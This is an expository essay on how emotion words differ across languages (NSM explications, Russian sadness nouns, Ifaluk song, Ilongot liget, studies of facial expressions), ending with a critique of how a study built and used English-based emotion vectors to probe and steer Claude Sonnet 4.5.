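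NSM definitions therefore distinguish emotion words almost entirely by the thought, since they usually describe the feeling only as good or bad. Every such definition includes valence. Arousal has no prime, so an analyst can mention it only indirectly, for instance by describing what happens in the body. In Jackson and colleagues' networks, arousal was one of the two best predictors of which emotions share a word, so NSM definitions may be leaving out something that matters to speakers.

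The method is most useful for words that are hard to translate. Wierzbicka explains the Polish verb *tęsknić* roughly as the feeling of someone who is away from a person, felt something good when they were together and wants to be with that person now. English speakers can understand this explanation even though English has no single word for the feeling ("miss" and "pine" come close).

### "Sad", *grust'* and *pečal'*

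Sadness is the first worked example in Wierzbicka's *Emotions Across Languages and Cultures* (1999). The book groups emotion words by the thoughts typical of each emotion and gives each group a heading in simple words. "Sad", "grief" and "despair" are under "Something bad happened", and words for fear are under "Bad things can happen". Another group has the heading "I don't want things like this to happen". Her definition of "sad" is roughly as follows.

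1. X feels something.
2. People sometimes know that something bad has happened.
3. They don't want things like this to happen.
4. They know that they can't do anything about it.
5. They feel something bad because of this.
6. X feels something like this.

The second line distinguishes sadness from fear, since a frightened person is thinking of something that has not happened yet. It also doesn't specify whom the bad thing happened to, so a person can be sad about a stranger's death. The third line might also fit an angry person, but the fourth, helplessness, would not, because angry people typically want to do something about what happened. The last line compares X's feeling with that of someone who has the typical thought. X doesn't have to be thinking of anything in particular, so English speakers can say "I feel sad and I don't know why".

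Russian has two common nouns for sadness, *grust'* and *pečal'*, and Wierzbicka holds that neither is an exact equivalent of the English word. In *Grammatika pechali*, Shmelev and Kalyuga distinguish *grust'* as a mood from *pečal'* as an emotional state, each with its own characteristic duration, depth and intensity. They belong to a Moscow school of conceptual analysis and do not rely on Wierzbicka's primes, so their distinction is independent support for her claim that the Russian words are not interchangeable.

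Their distinction can be compared with the definition of "sad" line by line. The lines about something bad and about feeling bad fit both Russian nouns reasonably well, but the nouns differ in how their definitions end. A mood needs no particular thought, so a definition of *grust'* can end as the English one does, with a feeling like that of a person who has the typical thought. If *pečal'* is a state with a definite cause, its definition needs another line, in which the person actually thinks that something bad has happened. The explication of "happy" ends with a line of this kind. Any regular difference in duration would need a further line with a prime such as A LONG TIME or FOR SOME TIME.

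English "sadness" covers both cases. A Russian translator who finds "her sadness" in an English novel has to decide whether the character is in a low mood or grieving over something, which the author may have left open. An English translator who writes "sadness" for both nouns loses the Russian author's distinction, as would a word list with the single heading SADNESS. English makes distinctions of its own, with words such as "sorrow" and "grief", so neither language is more precise overall.

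*Opyt klasternogo analiza* (Apresjan 2011) compares whole clusters of Russian and English emotion words, including those for sadness, joy, disgust, pity and shame. Individual words often differed considerably, but for most emotions the clusters as a whole differed less than linguists usually claim. Both languages had words for similar types of emotion, with similar causes and strength. This is compatible with Wierzbicka's comparison, which concerns single words, but it weakens the impression that Russian and English speakers have very different ideas of sadness. Someone who lacks an equivalent of *pečal'* can still pick out the same cases with "sorrow" or a short phrase.

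### The universals that Wierzbicka accepts

It would be easy to mistake all this for relativism, the view that emotions have nothing in common across cultures. In *Emotional universals*, the last chapter of the 1999 book, Wierzbicka rejects that reading and says that false universals get in the way of finding true ones. She proposes eleven working hypotheses of her own. Amberber (2001), in *Testing emotional universals in Amharic*, lists several of them:

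- Every language has a word for FEEL.
- People can describe feelings as good or bad in every language.
- Every language has emotive interjections, like English "wow", for feelings that involve a thought.
- Every language has some terms for such feelings.
- Every language has words that overlap in meaning with "angry", "afraid" and "ashamed", though they need not match them.

"Sad" is not among the three English words in the last hypothesis, although it appears on most psychologists' lists of basic emotions.

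Amberber examined these hypotheses using evidence from Amharic, a Semitic language of Ethiopia. Even the hypothesis about FEEL requires some interpretation in Amharic. The verb for "feel" shares a root with the verb for "hear", and speakers use it in a construction that means something like "it was felt to me". NSM researchers are used to such cases and treat "feel" and "hear" as two meanings with related forms. On this view, Amharic has a word for FEEL, but analysts have to separate its meaning from HEAR to identify it.

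Junker and Blacksmith (2006), in *Are there emotional universals?*, tested all eleven hypotheses on East Cree and confirmed eight. They found that not all languages commonly use figurative expressions about the body, such as "broken heart" in English. The three failures in this one language are a problem for the list, but they also show that some of the hypotheses are specific enough to be wrong.

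The hypothesis about "angry", "afraid" and "ashamed" is harder to refute because it sets no minimum amount of overlap. Almost any word for an unpleasant feeling towards someone who has done something bad overlaps somewhat with "angry". These tests also come from within or near the tradition they examine. For example, Amberber's chapter appeared in a volume that Wierzbicka co-edited. A linguist with no stake in the theory might have been less willing to interpret a verb related to "hear" as expressing FEEL.

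### Objections and replies

A critic can say that the primes are too easy to defend, because whenever a language seems to lack one, the analyst can claim that the prime is one sense of a word with a broader meaning. The same problem arose with the Dargwa word for grief and anxiety.

Goddard and Ye can answer this with the grammar of the primes. If a verb means "hear" with one kind of object and "feel" with "something bad" or a part of the body, that is some evidence that it has two meanings. A thesis on WANT, listed by NSM Approach, proposes explicit criteria for deciding whether expressions in two languages are equivalent. Such rules reduce the analyst's freedom, but someone, usually a bilingual linguist who knows what the theory predicts, still has to judge whether an Amharic sentence means the same as an English one.

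Explications are also hard to check. Researchers test them by putting the definition in place of the word in real sentences and asking whether the meaning changes. There are no strict rules for writing one, and Baartmans and colleagues report that experts sometimes spend weeks or months on a single definition. Two careful analysts could disagree over a line in the definition of "sad" with no obvious way to settle it, since both would be relying on their own intuitions about English.

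Some researchers have replied by collecting more evidence from speakers. A 2022 study of Danish and German words for sadness, listed by NSM Approach, used a corpus of real texts to distinguish the senses and consultations with speakers to build the definitions. In *Something bad can now happen to me here*, Vanhatalo, Tissari and colleagues (2019) asked Finnish speakers to match definitions with the Finnish words for anger, disgust, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise. The participants made the expected matches. This shows that the definitions capture something speakers recognise, but a definition can fit "sadness" better than "joy" or "surprise" and still contain a wrong line or lack a necessary one.

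Goddard and Ye also reply more generally that questionnaires, interviews and experiments in which people report their feelings during the day all rely on words. Psychologists who avoid semantics therefore still depend on someone's intuitions about meaning, but don't examine them. Goddard and Ye say that a researcher who converts a foreign speaker's answer into the nearest English word alters its meaning. This is a persuasive criticism of careless translation, but a weaker defence of explications in particular, because a researcher could also improve a translation by asking speakers about many concrete situations, without any primes.

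Finally, even a perfect definition of a word may reveal little about its speakers. *Russian and English Emotional Concepts* warns that languages regularly have untranslatable words, which do not by themselves show that their speakers see the world differently. Goddard and Ye accept this and claim only that a community probably finds the experiences it has named important. Their claim is plausible for "Schadenfreude", though a word can also survive because it is short and useful, or because a neighbouring language had it.

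### Explications written by language models

Explications take so long to write that computer scientists have tried to automate the work. Baartmans and colleagues trained two small language models, which they call DeepNSM, to write explications for words of all kinds, not only emotion words.

One measure, legality, shows how far the definition keeps to the primes. Words that are neither primes nor grammatical filler count as "molecules", which NSM permits but discourages. The formula is

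legality = 10 × (*primes* − *molecules*) / *all words*

A definition entirely in primes scores 10. In the larger DeepNSM model's definitions, 63.9% of the words were primes and 10.4% were molecules, which gives a score of about 5.4.

Substitutability is a mechanical version of the linguist's test of putting the definition in place of the word. The researchers hide a word in a passage and ask a language model to guess it, with and without the definition. The basic gain is

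Δ = log *p*(*w* | *x*, *e*) − log *p*(*w* | *x*)

where *w* is the hidden word, *x* the passage and *e* the explication. If the definition raises the probability of "sad" from 1% to 20%, the gain is about 3. The score also rewards definitions that lose information when their last lines are cut, which suggests that they contain no padding, and definitions that still work when the program removes sentences from the passage.

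| Source of the definition | Legality | Substitutability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet dictionary | −4.7 | 12.14 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.1 | 6.40 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 6.95 | 22.9 |
| DeepNSM, larger model | 5.4 | 7.34 | 24.6 |

The combined score has a maximum of 100, so even the best result is low. Dictionary definitions helped a model guess the word much better than any explication did. Baartmans and colleagues call this misleading, because dictionary definitions use few primes and sometimes repeat the word they define. But only 10% of them repeated the word, which probably cannot account for the whole gap. The explications scored higher overall only because the combined score also rewards the use of primes.

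Gemini wrote over 440,000 candidate definitions, and the researchers used their combined score to choose about 44,000 for the training data. It is therefore not surprising that DeepNSM did well on that score. In a blind ranking, which is better evidence, the DeepNSM models came first 46% of the time, against 28% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini.

To test translatability, the researchers used Google Translate to translate definitions into five languages for which it has little data, and then back into English. In Kinyarwanda, the overlap with the original text was 55.6 for the larger DeepNSM model's explications and 35.1 for dictionary definitions. In Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, the figures were 23.3 and 19.6. Short, common words are more likely to come back unchanged whatever they mean, so this is weak evidence that a Kinyarwanda speaker would understand the definition as intended.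 Baartmans and colleagues say that people should check the definitions before relying on them.

Other researchers have begun to use explications to study how models process emotion. Xing and Cambria (2026), in *Faithful by Definition*, built a program that first turns a text about an event into an explication, so that the explanation for an emotion label comes before the label. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on four models with one to nine billion parameters. The models read explications of 13 emotions, mostly from the published NSM literature, without seeing the emotion words. They picked the intended emotion 54% to 85% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. When they read descriptions based on appraisals, such as how pleasant an event was and who was responsible for it, they picked the intended emotion 25% to 42%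 of the time.

In the same experiments, the researcher also steered the smallest model by adding combined vectors for primes to its activations, such as I, DO and BAD for guilt. Averaged over four emotions, these combinations raised the model's score for the target emotion by 3.73, compared with 1.29 for the best single appraisal vector. On a model with nine billion parameters, the method had almost no effect (0.02). The models can therefore recognise an emotion from its definition, but there is little evidence that they generally build emotions out of primes internally. The experiments also did not test whether the primes are universal. Models may process other languages through an internal representation close to English, so the researcher recommends testing with texts by native speakers of a very different language and, ideally, with a model trained without English.

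## Anger, Ifaluk song and Ilongot liget

Wierzbicka's claim that "anger" is as much a product of a particular culture as Ifaluk *song* or Ilongot *liget* is hard to judge without knowing how people use those two words. The anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied *song* (which has nothing to do with singing) on Ifaluk in 1977 and 1978. The anthropologists Michelle Rosaldo and her husband Renato encountered *liget* while living with the Ilongot from 1967 to 1969 and again in 1974.

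### *Song*

Ifaluk is an atoll of half a square mile in Micronesia, where about 430 people lived by fishing, gardening and gathering. Chiefs headed the clans, and everyone's rank depended on clan, gender and age. Lutz (1981), in *Situation Based Emotion Frames And The Cultural Construction of Emotions*, explains that people there feel *song* when someone breaks a rule or violates a shared value. Islanders told her that they are *song* when they hear false gossip about themselves, or when someone refuses them something they have a right to ask for. They can also be *song* at a person who walks upright in front of the men's house, which is taboo but harms nobody. Another of their examples was a pig that eats the food they have just made, presumably because its owner should have tied it up.

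Anyone can feel *song*, but rank affects who feels it towards whom. Lutz's later article, *Morality, Domination and Understandings of “Justifiable Anger” among the Ifaluk* (1990), describes it as directed mostly at people of lower rank. According to the website Peaceful Societies, which summarises the article, chiefs direct it at commoners, older people at younger people, and men at women. People of lower rank can claim to be *song* over an affront, or use the claim to challenge someone's power, but nobody seems to be *song* at the chiefs.

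*Song* leads to talk more than to blows. People gossip about it, and the offender soon hears of it and feels *metagu*, a fear of what the other person may do. Lorenzana's *Galit the Filipino Emotion* quotes Lutz as saying that the purpose of *song* is to change the offender's behaviour. Parents constantly remind children which actions would make others *song*. Lutz thinks all this helps keep violence rare on the island. Some anthropologists doubt that Ifaluk was so peaceful, and its people told legends of wars with other islands.

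Lutz translated *song* as "justified anger" but considered even this misleading. According to a psychologist's definition that she quotes, Americans get angry when something blocks their goals, including rules and their own lack of ability. On Ifaluk the rules are the moral order, and people feel *song* toward those who break them. The islanders have a separate word, *ngush*, for the feeling of having to obey a valid rule that interferes with one's comfort. "Justified anger" suggests that *song* is one type of anger and *ngush* another, but the islanders didn't describe them as versions of one emotion.

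Her other contrast is less convincing. Lutz compares the islanders' definitions with a study in which 50 Americans ticked phrases that described their experience of anger. The most popular was a rise in blood pressure (72%), and 52% ticked clenched fists. She concludes that English speakers define emotions by the body's response and the Ifaluk by the situation. But the Americans were describing how anger feels, and they might have mentioned situations, such as someone jumping a queue, if asked when people get angry. Lutz has other evidence about the Ifaluk, who explained their piles by situations when they sorted cards with emotion words on them. For instance, they said that all the words in a pile applied when someone interrupted their work. She also concedes that some English definitions mention situations.

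### *Liget*

The Ilongot, who now call themselves Bugkalot, are hunters and farmers in the mountains of northern Luzon in the Philippines. They numbered about 3,500 when Michelle Rosaldo wrote *Knowledge and Passion* (1980), her book about them. Until at least 1972, Ilongot men practised headhunting, which meant killing someone, cutting off the head and throwing it away.

Renato Rosaldo first thought that *liget* meant "energetic" or "productive", according to NPR's *Invisibilia* (2017). One evening he played some Ilongot friends a tape of a much-loved man who had recently died. The men's faces filled with rage, and they told him the tape made their hearts feel *liget* and made them want to take a head. In *Grief and a Headhunter's Rage*, he writes that older men explained headhunting in the same way, saying that rage from grief drove them to kill and that throwing away the head let them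 throw away the anger of their bereavement.

A person who is *song* always has someone to blame, but *liget* doesn't need an offender. In the men's explanation, the victim need not have caused the death they were grieving over. The famous cases involve men, because only men took heads, but the feeling also had peaceful results. Scot in Exile's *when headhunting stops* (2009), a blog post based on a historian's account of Michelle Rosaldo's work, says that *liget* motivated people to hunt.

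Fox (2018), in *Expressions of Austronesian Thought and Emotions*, summarises Michelle Rosaldo's account of how shame holds back *liget*, or anger, among the Ilongot. In her account, shame makes the heart heavy, and the heart becomes light when the anger is released. She thought that Ilongot adults cared less about protecting their hearts than about asserting that their hearts were as strong, and as "angry", as anyone else's.

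Writers have used many English words for *liget*, including "anger", "heat", "energy" and "envy" in the blog post and "high voltage" in NPR's account. Each is wrong by itself, since "rage" leaves out the hunting and "energy" leaves out the grief. "Envy" is relevant because, according to Mikkelsen in *The Shaman and the Shameful*, young men longed to take a head because it entitled them to wear red hornbill earrings, the sign of manhood.

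Mikkelsen, who did fieldwork among the Bugkalot in 2009 and 2010, also found that elders disagreed with one of Renato Rosaldo's explanations. While clearing land with a companion, Rosaldo had found an old bottle and asked whether Bugkalot people had made it. The man snapped that it was his grandfather's turd. Rosaldo thought he was irritated because he hadn't seen who left the bottle and so couldn't answer. Elders who heard the story forty years later were puzzled and amused, and said the man must have been sick of being ordered about and questioned all day. They hadn't been there, so they may be wrong. But if a researcher who spoke the language could misjudge what made one man angry, there is some reason to be wary of a short English gloss for *liget*.

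### An English morning in Ifaluk and Ilongot terms

Anthropologists writing in English describe other people's emotions in English words. The effect is easier to notice when another language's words are applied to English speakers. Suppose a nurse is leaving for an early shift when her car won't start. She swears and kicks a tyre. She fetches her bicycle, finds a neighbour's van blocking the gate and shouts at him until he moves it. Then she cycles to work faster than she ever has. She is still late, and her supervisor reprimands her under a punctuality rule she considers fair. A colleague would probably say she has been angry all morning.

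In Ifaluk terms, no single emotion lasts all morning, and the nurse's pulse and clenched fists hardly matter. The car has broken no rule, so she can't be *song* at it. The islanders have another word for the feeling that builds up over repeated small annoyances, which might fit if the car often fails. She is *song* at the neighbour if he knew he should keep the gate clear. She feels *ngush* about the punctuality rule. The supervisor, who had no emotion in the English version, is *song* at her, and she ought to feel *metagu*. Her shouting looks much worse than it did in English, because Ifaluk people dislike a hot-tempered person even more than a stingy one. Anyone who overheard her could be *song* at her too.

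In Ilongot terms the morning is again one episode, but with different contents, since *liget* could cover the kick, the shout and the fast ride. English speakers would treat the kick and the shout as signs of anger and the ride as exercise. Whether the neighbour was in the wrong matters less. An Ilongot friend might ask whether someone close to her had died recently, or whether she envied anybody, and whether the ride had made her heart lighter.

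Both descriptions are reconstructed from accounts in English, and native speakers would probably correct them, but neither is plainly false about the nurse. She would object that the Ifaluk version splits her morning into separate emotions, when her fury at the car made her shout at the neighbour. An islander could just as reasonably object to an English report that he was "angry" at both a thief on Monday and a fishing rule on Tuesday, because to him those feelings might be as different as fear and envy are to an English speaker.

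### Missing words and missing emotions

English speakers have no word for *ngush*, but anyone who has waited at a red light on an empty road knows roughly what it is. This is the obvious reply to people who infer from a missing word that the emotion is missing too. It also applies to Ifaluk speakers, who may have no exact equivalent of "anger" and still feel very much as the nurse did when something breaks.

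The best-known test case is sadness in Tahiti. In a passage from her book on emotion, which the blog Swiss Miss quoted in 2017, Barrett writes that Tahitians have "no concept" of sadness. She says that in situations Westerners would call sad, they feel ill, troubled, tired or unenthusiastic, and that their word *pe'ape'a* covers all of these.

The anthropologist Robert Levy spent two years in the early 1960s in the Society Islands, which include Tahiti. According to Gizmodo's *Can You Feel Something If You Don't Have a Word for It*, he found that Tahitians who lost someone felt the loss but said they felt "sick". He called such feelings "hypocognised", meaning that a culture has few words and ideas for them. Tahitians had plenty to say about anger, shame and fear, which he called "hypercognised". Levy thought both conditions help a society control feelings, some because people know them in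 obsessive detail and others, in his words, "by not being known".

Levy thought Tahitians had the emotional state without a well-developed concept of it. If Barrett is right that concepts help to make the emotion, a Tahitian mourner without the concept would be in a different state from a sad American. Levy and Barrett can agree about everything Levy saw and heard. Levy recognised the feeling as a response to loss because the mourners had just lost somebody and were in low spirits, which is how an English speaker recognises grief. A Tahitian in Boston could use the same kind of evidence to conclude that Americans suffer from *pe'ape'a* and wrongly divide it into "grief", "fatigue" and "worry".

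Levy's observations rule out the crudest inference, that people without a word for grief are indifferent to death. Nor is it safe to infer that people often feel an emotion because they have many words for it, since Levy reported that Tahitians talked a great deal about anger but seldom displayed it.

Renato Rosaldo provides rarer evidence, since he knew both vocabularies. Michelle Rosaldo died in a fall from a cliff during fieldwork in the Philippines, fourteen years after they had first gone there. Back in California, according to NPR, he had a feeling that American ideas about grief did not help him understand. One afternoon he pulled over and howled, and then he knew that this was *liget*. The feeling seems to have come before the word, as Levy would expect. But Rosaldo had spent years thinking about *liget*, so he already had the concept, and the word also helped him make sense of the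 feeling. He could not compare his feeling directly with that of the Ilongot men, who had wanted to take a head.

Lutz doubts that anyone could make such a comparison. In *Unnatural Emotions* (1988), she says that researchers have no privileged access to an emotional reality underneath what people say and do, and she treats the problem as one of translation. This is a sensible way to study how islanders use *song*, but it is hard to reconcile with her further claim in the book that emotional experience itself is "preeminently cultural". If researchers can learn about experience only through talk, differences in talk can't establish how much of the experience is cultural. Lutz seems to have been uneasy too. Diller, in *Song on Ifaluk, anger and wrath in Middle English*, describes her as a crown witness for people who think emotions are socially constructed, but one uncomfortable with the implications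 of her position.

### Evidence from faces and voices

Psychologists have tried to study emotion concepts without relying on vocabulary by using photographs. In 2014 Maria Gendron, Debi Roberson and colleagues, including Barrett, published *Perceptions of Emotion from Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, which compared Americans with the Himba, herders in north-western Namibia. Each participant sorted 36 photographs into piles by emotion. The photographs showed six people posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral expression.

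The Americans' piles roughly matched the categories the researchers expected. The Himba put the smiling faces in one pile and most of the wide-eyed faces in another, but scattered the rest over several piles. They also tended to name a pile after what the people in it were doing, such as "laughing" or "looking". In another condition, the experimenters supplied emotion words in the participants' own language, and both groups came closer to the expected piles, although large differences remained.

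The tasks were different, so this result need not conflict with the experiment on Yucatec Maya speakers. The Maya participants had to recognise a face they had just seen, while the Himba participants had to decide which faces belonged together. Someone can see that a scowl differs from a wrinkled nose and still not think the difference matters for sorting people by what they feel. The Himba study is therefore better evidence about emotion concepts than about eyesight. It is not evidence about whether Himba people feel anger, since the participants were judging strangers who were acting.

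Defenders of universal emotions have challenged Gendron's group most directly over voices. Sauter, Paul Ekman and colleagues had reported in 2010 that Himba listeners could pick which of two sounds matched a short story, such as one about a bereaved person. Gendron's group repeated the work with other methods and concluded that the Himba were mainly hearing whether a sound was pleasant or unpleasant. In a 2015 reply, Sauter, Ekman and colleagues said that the listeners also succeeded when both sounds were pleasant or both were unpleasant, which pleasantness alone can't explain. This answers the criticism well, but leaves open whether the listeners would have grouped the sounds in the same way without a story to guide them.

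Later work in Tanzania supports Gendron's side on faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies with the Hadza, who still collect much of their food in the wild, that found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in faces. The Hadza are an important test because universal expressions are usually explained as having evolved among hunter-gatherers.

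Ekman's side also has older evidence from people who posed facial expressions. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes how members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea showed what they would look like in various situations, for example if their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised expressions posed by Americans.

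The instruction in that experiment identified an emotion by a situation, much as Ifaluk speakers do when they define their emotion words. The experiment shows that the two groups connected a child's death with a similar face, which neither a dictionary nor photographs could have shown. But the participants were acting too, and people can know how a mourner should look without looking that way when they mourn. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* reports that critics in the 2010s also complained that the early studies had sampled few cultures and assumed that Western laboratory methods would work anywhere.

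*Attentional Bias to Facial Expressions of Different Emotions* measured which faces drew the attention of children and adolescents in Germany and among the Hai||om of Namibia, a reaction that requires neither words nor acting. Fearful faces attracted extra attention and angry ones did not. The two groups reacted similarly to negative expressions but differently to happy ones. The samples were small, the Hai||om saw no faces from their own ethnic group, and the researchers accept that the Hai||om may interpret the expressions differently. A child can look longer at a wide-eyed face without thinking of it as "afraid", much as the Himba sorted such faces together and said that the people were looking at something.

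To find out whether a Tahitian mourner and an American mourner are in the same state, a researcher would have to study the mourners themselves, for example by measuring their heart rates, voices and facial muscles after a death. Even that might not be enough, because Barrett reports that such measurements cannot distinguish one unpleasant emotion from another. If that is right, they could show that both mourners feel bad and have little energy, which the Tahitian has already said by calling himself sick, but Levy could not use them to decide whether to write down "grief" or *pe'ape'a*.

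## The 171 English emotion words applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can record every number that a language model computes, but they still need words to decide which numbers to compare. In their April 2026 study, Sofroniew and colleagues started from 171 English words and built an emotion vector for each one in Claude Sonnet 4.5. English affects the results at almost every step of their method, including steps that look like pure arithmetic.

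### The word list

In alphabetical order, the list runs from "afraid" to "worthless". It has many more words for some emotions than for others. It includes "angry", "enraged", "furious", "irate", "mad" and "outraged", as well as "annoyed", "irritated", "exasperated" and "frustrated", but for love it has little more than "loving" and "infatuated". The anger words differ mostly in strength or, as with "contemptuous" and "resentful", in attitude towards the other person. Cree has about 30 verbs for anger, and a list drawn from it would have distinguished kinds of anger by cause.

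Some of the 171 words do not name emotions in everyday English. "Sleepy", "tired" and "worn out" describe the body. "Stuck", "trapped" and "safe" describe a situation as much as a feeling, and "stubborn", "lazy" and "greedy" usually describe character. Wierzbicka observed that English speakers call hunger a feeling but not an emotion. The list omits "hungry", and by the same test it should omit "sleepy".

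Other common words are missing from the list, including "disappointed", "curious" and "confused", though it has "bewildered", "perplexed" and "puzzled". When the researchers asked the model how it felt and began its answer with "I feel", it continued with "engaged and attentive", two words that are not on the list and so have no vectors.

English grammar also influenced the list somewhat. The researchers asked for stories about a character "who is feeling" each word. That phrase suits adjectives, and every entry except "hope" is an adjective or works like one. The verb "miss", which English uses for the feeling of missing someone, does not fit the phrase. The list has "lonely" and "nostalgic", but neither means quite the same as "miss" or Polish *tęsknić*.

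### Stories that avoid the word

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories itself, each about a paragraph long. It wrote 12 stories for every word on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per word and 205,200 in all. Every word had the same topics so that the average for "desperate" would not simply reflect more stories about evictions. The model therefore also had to write about people who were calm or cheerful in bad circumstances. In one story for "happy", an inventor learns that somebody else has already patented his idea and drives home humming because he no longer has to risk his savings.

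The researchers told the model to write the stories without using the emotion word or any direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. They wanted vectors for emotion concepts rather than for the words themselves. They checked ten stories by hand for each of thirty emotions.

The word still determines what the story is about, even though it is banned from the text. The model had to work out what a "desperate" person does from what it had learned about the English word, and it had to decide what counts as a synonym. The happy inventor feels "relief flooding through my chest", although "relieved" is a separate entry on the list. Such overlap is hard to avoid when a list contains so many words with similar meanings.

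Many of the topics come from middle-class American life, such as being invited to a high school reunion, finding one's college application essay published as an example, or learning that one's apartment building is "going condo". None involves a chief, a taboo or a refusal to share food. A story about an "indignant" character may come close to Ifaluk *song*, but it describes the kind of thing that makes Americans indignant.

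The stories also rely heavily on bodily details, which the instructions encouraged. The researchers printed five sample stories for each of twelve emotions, and characters wipe their sweaty palms on their jeans in stories for "nervous", "guilty" and "desperate". Islanders on Ifaluk, who defined their emotion words by situations, might have thought this detail did little to distinguish one emotion from another.

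### Averaging and subtracting

The researchers then ran all the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. They skipped the first 49 tokens (pieces of text) of each story, because the emotion might not yet be apparent, and averaged the activations over the rest. They then averaged across the 1,200 stories for each word to get one list of numbers per word. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

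Such an average contains a great deal that has nothing to do with the emotion, including the fact that the text is a short story in English. To remove what all the stories share, the researchers subtracted the mean across all the emotions:

*v*(angry) = *a*(angry) − *m*

Here *a*(angry) is the average for the "angry" stories, *m* is the mean of the 171 averages, and *v*(angry) is the emotion vector before a final cleaning step. The subtraction should remove most traces of the stories being in English, but it can't remove the influence of English on how the stories are grouped, because it compares those groups. It also makes every vector depend on all 171 words.

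Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that the list contains only anger, with an average of (2, 0), and fear, with an average of (0, 2). The mean of the two is (1, 1), so the anger vector is (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1), which points towards anger and equally away from fear. Steering a model with this vector would make it both angrier and less afraid.

Adding joy at (−2, −2) moves the mean to (0, 0) and changes the anger vector from (1, −1) to (2, 0). The vector turns by 45 degrees and no longer points away from fear, although the stories about anger are unchanged. This also affects how a model's activations are read. A text with activations of (2, 2), equally angry and afraid, scores 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0 on the first anger vector and 2 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 4 on the second.

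The effect is much smaller with a long list. Adding one word to a list of *n* words moves the mean by 1/(*n* + 1) of the distance from the old mean to the new word. If 171 words had an average of (1, 1), adding joy at (−2, −2) would move the mean by 3/172, or about 0.017, in each dimension. The anger vector would turn by about one degree, even though joy in this example is three times as far from the mean as anger is.

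Dropping any single word from the list of 171, such as "sleepy", would therefore not matter much. Adding or dropping a whole group of similar words matters more. If 151 words averaged (1, 1) and the researchers added 20 words that all lay at (−2, −2), the anger vector would turn by about 19 degrees. Real words never all lie at one point, so the shift would usually be smaller. But a list with so many words for anger could plausibly include 20 near-synonyms, and a list-maker can easily add that many without meaning to change anything.

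The difference between two vectors does not depend on the list. In the example, anger minus fear is (2, −2) whether or not the list includes joy. Claims about how the model separates anger from fear are therefore safer than claims about the direction of anger by itself.

The last step removes features unrelated to emotion. The model wrote neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and the researchers found the main directions in which its activations varied on that text. They took enough of these directions to account for half the variation and removed them from every emotion vector. The instructions for these dialogues excluded thanks, enthusiasm and even polite phrases such as "I'd be happy to help". This choice probably made little difference, since the researchers report that their main findings also hold without the step.

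### Valence, arousal and ten groups

To see how the 171 vectors are organised, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, in descending order. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%, according to one caption (the graph labels give 27% and 14%). The first ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second separated serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones.

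An earlier study had collected human ratings of valence and arousal for 45 of the 171 words. Across these words, the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. The match is good for valence and moderate for arousal, whose ratings account for less than half of the variation in the second component.

Sofroniew and colleagues find this result unsurprising and treat it as a check that the vectors make sense. They expect that a much simpler program would find similar structure in the stories, or even in the emotion words alone. The two components together leave about 59% of the variation unexplained, including most of what distinguishes "ashamed" from "heartbroken" or "angry" from "terrified".

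The researchers also had a program sort the vectors into ten groups. Claude supplied the names.

| Group | Words | Some of its members |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, thrilled, optimistic |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, patient, safe |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, thankful, relieved |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, greedy, vengeful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
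| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, docile, sleepy |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | angry, stubborn, skeptical |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | afraid, amazed, disgusted |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | sad, nostalgic, infatuated |

Most of these groups look sensible to an English speaker, but some placements are unexpected. "Disgusted" is among the fear words rather than with "angry", where a Yucatec Maya speaker might have put it. "Vengeful" is with "proud" rather than "hostile". The researchers set the number of groups at ten, and a different number would have grouped some words differently.

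Prompts that differ only in a number give better evidence that the vectors track more than vocabulary. In one, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous, keeping the rest of the wording nearly constant, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell. The sentence contained no frightening words, so a vector that responded only to such words would probably have changed little.

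### Steering the model's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors influence what the model chooses. They wrote 64 activities, from being "trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings, and asked the model to choose one from every possible pair. They converted the choices into Elo scores, a type of rating best known from chess. Being trusted scored 2465, formatting data in spreadsheets 1374 and cheating the elderly 583.

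Activities with high scores tended to produce high readings for pleasant emotions while the model read about them. Across the 64 activities, the score correlated with the "blissful" reading at 0.71 and with the "hostile" reading at −0.74. The researchers then repeated all the choices, steering the model with a vector only while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with an unsteered one would now win about 77% of their contests after "blissful" steering and about 15% after "hostile" steering.

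These shifts are large, and the pattern held across the 35 vectors the researchers tried. The better a vector's reading predicted the original preferences, the more steering with it changed them (*r* = 0.85). So the vectors affect the model's choices.

The experiment provides less evidence about the English categories. How well a vector predicted preferences depended largely on how pleasant the emotion was, with a correlation of 0.76 between predictive power and valence ratings. Claude supplied these ratings, which agreed closely with human ratings where both existed. "Blissful" may have worked mainly because it is very pleasant, and a word for something very pleasant in any other language might have produced a vector that worked about as well.

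Another reason for caution is that the steering in the preference experiment was strong, at half the typical size of the activations. When the researchers asked the model to describe an activity under steering of that strength, it tended to lose track of what the activity was. With "blissful", its description of cheating elderly people turned into a message about brightening someone's day. At a lower strength, the model still recognised the fraud but called it "delightful and heartwarming". Part of the 212-point rise may therefore come from the model misreading an activity rather than liking it more.

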